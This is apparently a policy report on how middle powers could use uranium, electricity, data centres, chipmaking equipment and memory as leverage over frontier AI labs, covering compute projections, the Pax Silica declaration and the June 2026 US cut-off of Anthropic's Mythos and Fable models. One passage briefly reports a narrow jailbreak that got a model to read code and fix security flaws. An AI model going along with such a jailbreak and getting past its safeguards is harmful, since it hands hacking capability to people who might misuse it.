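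A cut in Canadian uranium exports would take time to have an effect. Uranium oxide needs several stages of processing before it reaches a reactor, which then runs for eighteen months or two years between refuellings. American operators' uranium stocks also rose by 9% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *US nuclear reactor operators bought less U3O8, held more inventory in 2025* (2026). Canada and Australia together supply 47% of purchases, so a joint cut would be much harder to replace than a Canadian one. But it would threaten the electricity of millions of households in order to influence a few AI companies. The safeguards conditions of the 1970s were easier to justify because they concerned what buyers did with the uranium itself.

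### What a host government can do

A government with a data centre on its territory does not have to disrupt its neighbours' electricity to affect an AI company. It has four main powers:

- Jurisdiction. Its courts can order the operator to preserve records, fine it or seize equipment. These orders may not reach the model's developer, which can rent the processors from abroad.
- Inspection. Officials can count the processors, check physical security and measure how much power the site draws. To find out what a model can do, they would also need the developer's cooperation.
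- Planning and grid conditions. A company needs land, permits, water and usually a grid connection before it can open, so the government can set terms while the company is still waiting.
- Shutdown. The government can order the operator to stop or cut the site's power.

A shutdown would cost an AI company far more than a surcharge like Ontario's. A one-gigawatt site would pay C$240,000 a day at C$10 per megawatt-hour. The site might hold $35 billion of computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $19 million, over a hundred times the daily surcharge.

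Canadian provinces already choose which data centres get power. Since 2023 Quebec has required a minister's approval for new connections of 5 megawatts or more. Ontario passed a law in late 2025 that lets the government set requirements for data centres before they connect, so that it can favour those with more local benefits. In early 2026 British Columbia opened a competition for 300 megawatts of supply for AI projects and 100 megawatts for other data centres. These governments mostly wanted to protect households from higher bills and win jobs, and none of the three schemes appears to require testing or reporting of AI models. Provinces could use these powers to impose such a requirement, although a province would be an unusual authority to judge a frontier model.

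Some host governments are giving up part of their ability to switch off a data centre. Alberta gives priority to data centres that bring their own power. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, to match their demand. These are sensible ways to protect a crowded grid, but a site with its own gas turbines can keep running after the grid operator disconnects it. To shut it down, the government would then have to rely on a legal order or cut off the gas.

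Australia has some of the strongest legal powers over operators. Under its critical infrastructure law, the home affairs minister can direct an operator to take or stop an action when there is a serious security risk and weaker measures would not be enough. The law covers data centres mainly when they serve governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure. A site that only trained a foreign company's models might not be covered, so Australia would probably need to amend the law before using it for AI safety.

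### Where frontier training takes place

These powers matter less if frontier labs train their models elsewhere. Developers rarely disclose where they train a model, but the largest known sites for American labs are in the United States, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, and the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China 15%. That left about 10% for all other countries, and much of it probably served users or trained smaller models. Akimitsu's count of frontier models by country does not show where the models were trained, since it is based on the developer's nationality.

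More capacity is planned. In December 2025 OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC signed a memorandum to plan an A$7 billion AI campus in Sydney, and the United Arab Emirates is hosting a much larger project in return for access to American models. A country hosting a site that mainly answers users' questions could still interrupt a lab's income. But doing so would also cut off customers, many of them probably the country's own citizens and companies, and the lab would keep training its next model in Texas.

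### How easily a company could move

Moving the model itself is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 billion bits per second, the transfer takes:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

To resume an unfinished training run, the company would also need to copy other records several times larger, which might take a few hours. But it would still need somewhere to run the model, and large blocks of processors are rarely idle during a shortage. A host therefore has the most influence when it holds a large share of a lab's computing power and other sites are full.

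Before it builds a data centre, a company can still choose another country. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019 and resumed them cautiously in 2022, by which time developers were turning to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. A middle power that demanded outside testing of models while its neighbours did not could lose investment in the same way. The demand would be less likely to drive companies away if several likely hosts made it together, or if the country making it could offer power years earlier than anyone else.

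Once the site is open, the company has sunk money into buildings and power connections that it cannot take away. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign investor gets good terms at first, then loses bargaining power as its investment becomes harder to withdraw. Data centres fit the theory less well than the mines and oilfields he devised it for. Processors become outdated within about five years, so the host soon needs the company to invest again. Many processors are also American designs that need an American licence, so Washington could retaliate by withholding the next shipment.

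Chatham House advises middle powers that align with a superpower to use assets such as energy when they make the agreement, and to write down the conditions under which either side may suspend it. The best time for a host to set terms is probably when a company has chosen a site and is waiting for its grid connection. Requirements to report incidents and admit inspectors would then burden the company far less than a year's delay. A demand to halt training would more likely drive the company to another country.

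## How soon a supply cut would slow frontier AI

A host government can stop a data centre within hours by cutting its power. Withholding most other inputs takes longer to have an effect. If a country withholds lithography machines, memory or minerals, AI companies get fewer new processors but can keep running the ones they already have. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of each processor, so AI would continue to improve after the supply cut.

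### Hardware and algorithmic efficiency

A simple model combines the two sources of growth:

effective compute = installed hardware × algorithmic efficiency

Installed hardware is the total processing power of the AI chips in use. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a lab gets from a given amount of computation. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. After a complete cut, hardware stays roughly constant, so effective compute grows only as fast as efficiency.

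Analysts count hardware in H100-equivalents, after a processor Nvidia launched in 2022. The world had more than 15 million of them by January 2026, according to *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder). *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million, but a higher starting figure would scale up every number below without changing the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were new. Additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). At that rate, companies would have added 25 million in 2026, bringing the stock to 40 million.

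Suppose that all deliveries of new processors stop at the end of 2026 and efficiency triples every year:

| End of year | Hardware without a cut (millions) | Hardware with a cut (millions) | Effective compute without a cut (2026 = 1) | Effective compute with a cut (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 102 | 40 | 7.7 | 3 |
| 2028 | 259 | 39 | 58 | 8.8 |

The stock of processors hardly shrinks because most of them are new. If processors last five years, only the roughly one million from before 2024 would have retired by the end of 2028. Even if a tenth of the working processors failed each year and nobody could replace them, 81% would still work after two years.

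The cut would therefore slow growth in effective compute by almost half, so 12 months of normal growth would take about 22 months. But the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold the same growth would take only 15 months.

Some evidence suggests that training efficiency is improving more slowly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year, and growth that now takes 12 months would take 30 months after a cut. On the other hand, the start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*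 that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

The formula also treats hardware and efficiency as independent, but they are linked. Labs test new methods on the same processors, and some methods pay off only in very large training runs, so efficiency might improve more slowly without new hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

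A single lab could also keep expanding by taking over processors that others use now. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about a ninth of the world's stock, and its fleet was quadrupling each year. If it quadrupled in 2026 and again after the cut, it would need two-thirds of all the processors in the world. One lab might manage this for a year, but several could not do it at once.

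### Five cuts compared

A real cut would probably cover one input and take time to reach data centres. Published estimates of these delays are hard to find, so the table below gives rough ones, based on these assumptions:

- A chip takes five months to get from the lithography machine to a working server.
- Chipmakers use about 300 EUV machines, and ASML would have added 60 a year. Each new machine takes seven months to install and approve.
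- Chipmakers hold three months of EUV parts. Once these run out, they lose 5% of their working machines every month.
- Three months' worth of Korean memory is in stock or already in assembly. Micron keeps its 18% share for the first year, then triples its planned output during the second.
- Buyers have stockpiled a year's supply of gallium, and find other sources or pay more once it runs out.
- Canada stops exporting electricity to the United States.

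| What the supplier withholds | Delay before new AI capacity falls | Fall after one year | Fall after two years | Total AI compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | 12 months | None | 17% | 6% lower |
| EUV parts and servicing | 8 months | 19% | 56% | 26% lower |
| Korean high-bandwidth memory | 3 months | 82% | 46% | 54% lower |
| A stockpiled mineral (gallium) | At least 12 months | None | Close to none | About the same |
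| Canadian electricity | Hours, and some running machines stop too | Under 2% | Close to none | About the same |

Each fall is measured against what companies would otherwise have been adding at that point. Because the world's total stock of AI compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year, even a large loss causes a fairly short delay. Two years after the cut, the world would be less than a month behind without new EUV machines, about four months behind without servicing, and about ten months behind without Korean memory.

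Withholding new EUV machines, the best-known chokepoint, would have little effect. New machines add perhaps a fifth to existing capacity each year, and chipmakers could protect AI processors by making fewer phone chips. Refusing the parts and engineers needed for servicing, which the MATCH Act could require for some Chinese factories, would have an effect much sooner. The servicing estimate is the least certain. If chipmakers lost 2% of their machines a month, the fall after two years would be 28%, and at 10% a month it would be 81%.

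The mineral estimate applies to a buyer that has prepared. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that supply-chain vulnerabilities can take years to remove, so a Chinese supply cut could do much more damage to a buyer with no stockpile.

### Faster progress since early 2026

A delay of a year matters more if models improve a lot in that year. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

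loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by this measure and use it in shared safety standards.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

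The cause of this acceleration matters to a supplier as much as its size, because a cut would weaken an acceleration that came from bigger training runs on new processors but have much less effect on one that came from better methods. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that both probably contributed. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. That would make the recent pace partly a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's explanation. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

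Loss also fails to capture much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that capability among open models with equally good pretraining rose about half as fast as at the open frontier. Labs could therefore make considerable progress after a cut without larger pretraining runs, although reinforcement learning also needs processors.

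AI's growing role in AI research could further weaken the effect of a cut, because labs can use the processors they already have to look for more efficient methods. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If AI's contribution raised efficiency growth from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, effective compute would grow almost 100-fold in the two years after a complete cut. That is more than the 58-fold growth in the table above, which assumes that new processors keep arriving but efficiency only triples each year.

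People disagree about how much AI has sped up research so far. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and that OpenAI's had sped up similarly in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Both speedups may instead have come from the labs learning, at different times, to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

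### Whether governments could still restrain AI later

If hardware matters less each year, a government that waits may find it has nothing useful to withhold. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made a broader version of this argument in August 2026. In his account, governments that decided to stop dangerous AI development would need to ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory and restrict research that made the computation limit easier to evade. They would also need to verify that rivals were doing the same.

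Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option, and sorts them by how easy each would be to reverse. Governments could still curb AI companies' political influence, for example, but they could hardly make researchers forget a more efficient algorithm or prove that every copy of a dangerous model was gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, he recommends acting early.

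His plan works only if chips can be traced, and for now most of them probably can be. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At perhaps $30,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run by Barnett's own upper figure for the number required.

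The time left depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and the cited estimates, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, are too far apart to be much help. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 processors today, a single processor would be enough to train it after about ten and a half years of improvement at the 3-fold rate, or after less than three years at the 60-fold rate.

Barnett's assumption that existing models are safe enough to leave running is more doubtful. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. Labs already rely on their models for research, so some models may be close to meeting that definition. If so, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how labs train them, which Barnett thinks would be far harder than monitoring training alone.

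Barnett also recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, because governments can then watch a few factories instead of many. Middle powers hold much of that supply chain, but cutting off supplies could end the concentration. South Korea made more of its own hydrogen fluoride after Japan's export controls, and an AI power that lost Dutch machines or Korean memory would have even more reason to build replacements. Barnett's argument therefore supports early conditions on tracking and monitoring much better than it supports a cut.

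### Rising demand for new processors

AI companies need processors to serve customers as well as to train models, and growing customer demand strengthens suppliers' position. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens users want grows roughly 10-fold. If both trends continue, demand will roughly triple relative to supply each year, even without a cut.

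Spending has risen accordingly. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026 and is growing 4-fold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In March, Nvidia's chief executive expected the company to sell at least $1 trillion of its newest processors through 2027 and still fall short of demand, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Dylan expects ASML to become a key bottleneck as demand grows, so halting the supply of new EUV machines might hurt more in 2028 than the table above suggests.

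A cut would therefore hurt AI companies' income before it slowed their research much. With a fixed number of processors, a lab would have to turn away customers, raise prices or take computing power from its researchers. Investors might react even earlier, as soon as a supplier made a credible threat. Better algorithms would reduce the damage by letting each processor serve more people, though cheaper AI tends to attract more use.

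A supplier therefore has more influence over a lab's business than over the progress of AI. A lab might well accept outside testing to protect next year's growth. A supplier that wanted to halt development would have to maintain the cut for years, and the lab could keep improving its models for much of that time.

### American and Chinese labs

A memory cut would hurt American labs more than Chinese ones, because American labs buy most of the new processors. About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese labs would still be affected. IFP reports that Nvidia was restarting production of its H200 processor for China, and the H200 also uses high-bandwidth memory.

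Losing parts and servicing for the DUV machines in Chinese chip factories could reduce China's own chip production within months. Halting supplies of new EUV machines would not affect these factories, which already cannot buy them. Research that Stewart summarises finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain as a whole. A cut in mineral supplies from Australia or Canada would have little effect on China, which refines most of its own.

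A cut that stopped only American growth could quickly narrow the gap between the United States and China. If the American stock started at 7.2 times China's and stopped growing while China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little under three years. To avoid helping either side, suppliers would probably have to stop exporting Korean memory and servicing DUV machines at the same time, which would require at least South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to act together.

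## Trading supply for access to AI models, 2025 to 2026

South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan already belong to Pax Silica, a group for AI supply chains launched in December 2025, but the United States leads it, and its purpose is to keep supplies moving. It offers members a share in American technology in return for cooperation on chips, minerals and energy. Suppliers have mostly wanted Washington to give them access to processors, investment and, increasingly, the best AI models. In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off access to those models. Researchers have proposed several ways for suppliers to protect themselves, but most of these proposals have little to do with how safely labs develop AI.

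### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington think tank. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. Canada, Taiwan and the European Union attended the launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, which also prints the original text.

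Members take on very few obligations. They "encourage" joint projects, "seek" to build trusted networks and "intend" to cooperate more closely on security, with no budget, deadline or penalty. The most valuable line for a middle power is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Elsewhere, the declaration lists frontier models as part of the technology supply chain, so a member could reasonably expect the promise to cover them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that it did not yet come with any licensing requirements.

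A later version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which Lithuania's government has published, is noticeably milder about China, although neither version names the country:

| Subject | December 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on suppliers | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Overproduction | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Sensitive technology | Protection from "countries or entities of concern" | Protection, with no mention of such countries |
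| Networks and data centres | "only trusted" networks, outside the control of countries of concern | "trusted" networks |
| President Trump | Recalls his call for American economic leadership | No mention |

The changes probably made it easier for governments that trade heavily with China to sign. They also show that the wording could be revised, but nobody added anything about AI safety. Both versions call "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, which is the only phrase that comes close to the subject. Neither mentions testing, incident reports, the protection of model weights or any limit on development.

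A separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, had 35 signatories by August. The signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI. The statement is not binding, but a signatory that later put safety conditions on its exports could expect American officials to quote the statement in response.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said in June that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to coordinating with allies on specific threats such as cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington would therefore be much more likely to accept a request to share information about AI-assisted hacking than a request for joint rules on frontier models.

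The United States may also object to rival groups. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August. According to the draft, signatories of the AI statement cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter.

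### Why the Netherlands and the EU joined

Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, signed the declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, during his visit to lobby against the MATCH Act. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives mainly economic reasons for joining, including more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the cabinet also hoped that looking like a reliable partner would convince Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough.

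The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In written answers to the Dutch parliament a week earlier, Sjoerdsma (2026) had objected mostly to the bill's reach into other countries, on the principle that each country makes its own export laws. In Washington he warned against "cooperation by force" (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). Pax Silica, by contrast, leaves the Dutch free to decide on every licence themselves.

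The Dutch had waited to sign Pax Silica until the EU could join, though Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own. France had delayed the EU. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that in March France would have voted against opening negotiations, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reported that French critics saw the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe.

The European Commission won over the member states with a written statement, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The declaration would not be legally binding, and the EU would keep control of its export policy and regulations. This protected the EU's testing rules for AI developers, but only for models on the European market. The Commission also planned to seek confirmation that the United States would sell the EU advanced chips without export restrictions. The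 only maker of the EUV machines used to print these chips is based in the EU.

Neither the Dutch nor the EU appears to have obtained a concession on the MATCH Act in return for signing.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the company considered the early version too dangerous for general release. It first gave access to the American government and a small number of mostly American firms. On 2 June 2026 it added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Canada among the countries, based on a Financial Times source.

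Soon afterwards Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5, a more restricted model, to the public. On 12 June the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

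Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government's letter contained no details to support a more serious view.

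The controls lasted 18 days. In late June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to selected American organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government later dropped that restriction too.

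Six months earlier, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had all signed the declaration that promised access, but this did not get them an exemption.

### How the suppliers responded

Australia had more to lose than most countries. Its cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, had negotiated access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in computer systems, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*. After the cut-off, the defence minister, Richard Marles, told a conference that Australia should "build some agency" in AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* quotes the remark and asks what that would look like.

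The Dutch and the EU signed Pax Silica while the cut-off was still in force. The Dutch government's announcement and the two press accounts of Sjoerdsma's visit discuss chips but not the models. By July, South Korea was promising reliable supply, and Ontario's threat in August was about tariffs. Japan's reaction is less clear.

Any of these governments may have mentioned its supplies in private, but in public they behaved like customers hoping for better treatment. The known reason for the reversal is the commitments Anthropic made, which were unrelated to lithography machines or memory chips.

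Still, the episode was a poor test of what suppliers would do under pressure. It lasted less than three weeks, and American customers also lost the models, so the US government faced complaints at home. A cut-off that lasted a year and spared Americans would give the Dutch or the Koreans a much stronger reason to threaten retaliation.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) focus on such a cut-off in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an October article from the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that a country's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. They combine these two unknowns into four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

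In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium on the best models is large. Better models need enormous amounts of compute, and labs have learned to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States has a motive to keep its best models at home because of their military and cyber abilities, and nobody else can supply an equivalent. A middle power's best protection is a place in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut it off. If the premium were small, the country could use an open model that was nearly as good, and losing access would matter far less.

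The premium is probably modest now, since Brookings describes the best open Chinese models as near the frontier. But a lag of a few months means a bigger difference in ability when models improve quickly, as they have since early 2026.

The argument is weakest on timing. Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are worth seeking in almost every future, and they cite Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. That investment took decades to pay off, and a country without a chokepoint today would have to build one while AI is progressing fast, when it has the least time. Fast progress could also weaken existing chokepoints if it came mostly from better methods.

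Other writers at Carnegie see more promise in using AI than in supplying it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* argues for building foreign policy around bottlenecks. The two ideas are complementary, because a country that relies on American models for its hospitals and factories has more to lose if Washington withdraws them.

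### Chips for access, with China as the fallback

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes the most explicit trade. Middle powers would keep sending chips and equipment to the United States. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

The reasoning is that the United States, in its race with China, cannot be sure of being first to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, so it needs its allies' chips and diplomatic support. But allies can set terms only if they have an alternative, and China is the only other source of frontier AI. On this reasoning, they must be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses their terms.

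A superintelligent AI might eventually make the United States strong enough to ignore its suppliers. To guard against this, allies would demand the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington broke the agreement. They would also ask for a superintelligence that refused to help any country attack or dominate the allies.

Forethought admits that threatening to supply China is well outside what governments would consider today. It also admits that the last demand, a promise that no future American government could undo, would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI, and that outsiders would find it very hard to verify.

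The fallback of selling to China in return for Chinese models is the step most likely to fail. The United States could use its own export rules to block the sales, and South Korea and Japan would risk losing American military protection in exchange for models from a government that has cut off supplies before. If a supplier did carry out the threat, China would get more compute and its race with the United States would become closer, which would probably make both countries less willing to slow down for safety.

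Data centres are a more realistic part of the plan. Forethought suggests that middle powers host them in return for guaranteed access to AI, which would also strengthen AI companies against their own government. It also expects heavy use of AI to protect a country's access, because companies would be reluctant to lose the customers. In June, however, Anthropic had to cut off its foreign customers even though it was eager to keep them.

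### Specialisation and pooling

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four routes: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. The argument for specialising is that a country with limited money gains more influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the chain than by doing mediocre work in many. The Dutch example is discouraging, because ASML's monopoly has not protected the Netherlands from eight years of American pressure.

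Brookings prefers that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the expensive parts of AI, such as large training runs and testing, while keeping control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care about security and legal control as well as price. Their governments would create a market by agreeing to buy from one another.

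The obvious difficulty is money, since Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and concedes that existing European funds total tens of billions. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that building frontier models as well would cost around $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American technology companies expected to invest in 2026.

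Pooling would not remove the dependence on American hardware either. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, has 44 investors but plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, whose export the US government could restrict. At 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, these would draw about 69 megawatts, or 7% of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre.

Brookings also advises against using lithography machines or memory "as instruments of pressure", because this would provoke the confrontation the plan is meant to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will restrain both sides. But governments that rule out withholding supplies are relying on American goodwill, as the Dutch did in 2023.

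### Managed dependence

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, makes the fullest case for negotiating without threats. It concludes that Australia needs frontier AI but cannot build it, and should negotiate better terms for depending on the United States. Australia would seek access to the same models that Americans get, and enough American-run computing capacity in Australia for sensitive work.

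Australia would bargain with what Merchant calls "cooperative leverage". An asset provides this if the AI supply chain cannot function without it, engineers cannot design it out, and few others can supply it. Merchant thinks a non-allied country would also need to be able to withhold the asset, but that a threat to do so would be "incoherent" for Australia. American buyers value Australian supplies because they trust Australia, so a threat would destroy much of that value.

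Merchant admits that none of Australia's assets is strong enough yet. For gallium, getting there would require new plants. The one planned at Wagerup would provide about 32% of the gallium produced entirely outside China by 2028 or 2029, and a second at Pinjarra would raise that to 55%. These projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. The market is also small. If Wagerup's 100 tonnes a year is 32% of it, the total is about 310 tonnes, less than half of the capacity that China left unused in 2025.

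The other proposed assets are data-centre sites where American labs could train models, and government testing of AI for national security. Merchant expects training sites to help most, because companies could not easily withdraw the hardware.

Cooperative leverage leaves open what happens when cooperation fails. Merchant argues that formal agreements would make it politically damaging for Washington to withdraw access. Yet the United States has already suspended a technology agreement with Britain over unrelated trade disputes, as the report notes, and the June order made no exception for Australia despite its close defence ties. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* states the objection: "Agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty". That is true, but Australia has no better option for the most capable models.

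### Whether access competes with safety

Several of these proposals would use most of a supplier's bargaining power to secure access. Merchant wants Australia to grant data centres planning approval and grid connections only if the company guarantees capacity and prices. Each of those terms limits Australia's ability to also ask for incident reports or inspections before the company considers building elsewhere.

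The conflict between demanding access and demanding testing is milder than it first appears, because the two demands burden different parties. Labs want foreign customers, so the resistance to wider access comes mostly from the American government. The burden of outside testing falls mainly on the lab. A supplier could therefore press Washington for access and the lab for testing, and the lab might even support the request for access.

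Trading supply for access conflicts with pushing for stronger safety measures, such as a halt in AI development. A country that had organised its economy around each new American model would lose from a halt, and its own companies would lobby against one. It would also have given the United States a new way to retaliate. If the country threatened to withhold memory chips, the United States could cut off its hospitals' access to AI the same day. This makes the third condition for leverage, surviving retaliation, much harder to meet.

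Demands for access can also conflict with safety precautions. Merchant asks for the most capable models "without restriction" and at parity with American users. Parity alone is compatible with safety, since a lab could still withhold a dangerous model from everyone, but unrestricted access would not be. Anthropic's limits on the first Mythos model and the government's June order were both attempts, wise or not, to keep a hacking tool away from people who might misuse it.

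Access can protect a country from AI even if it doesn't change how labs build it. An agency that uses Mythos to find holes in its own networks can close them before a criminal with a similar model finds them. Some writers think middle powers should settle for this kind of protection and not try to influence development.

### What national AI safety institutes can test

Access could serve safety more directly through government institutes that test frontier models. Merchant counts ten governments in the institutes' international network. Britain's institute, founded in 2023, has £66 million a year (about A$132 million), nearly eighteen times the A$7.5 million that Australia's has. Canada's has C$10 million.

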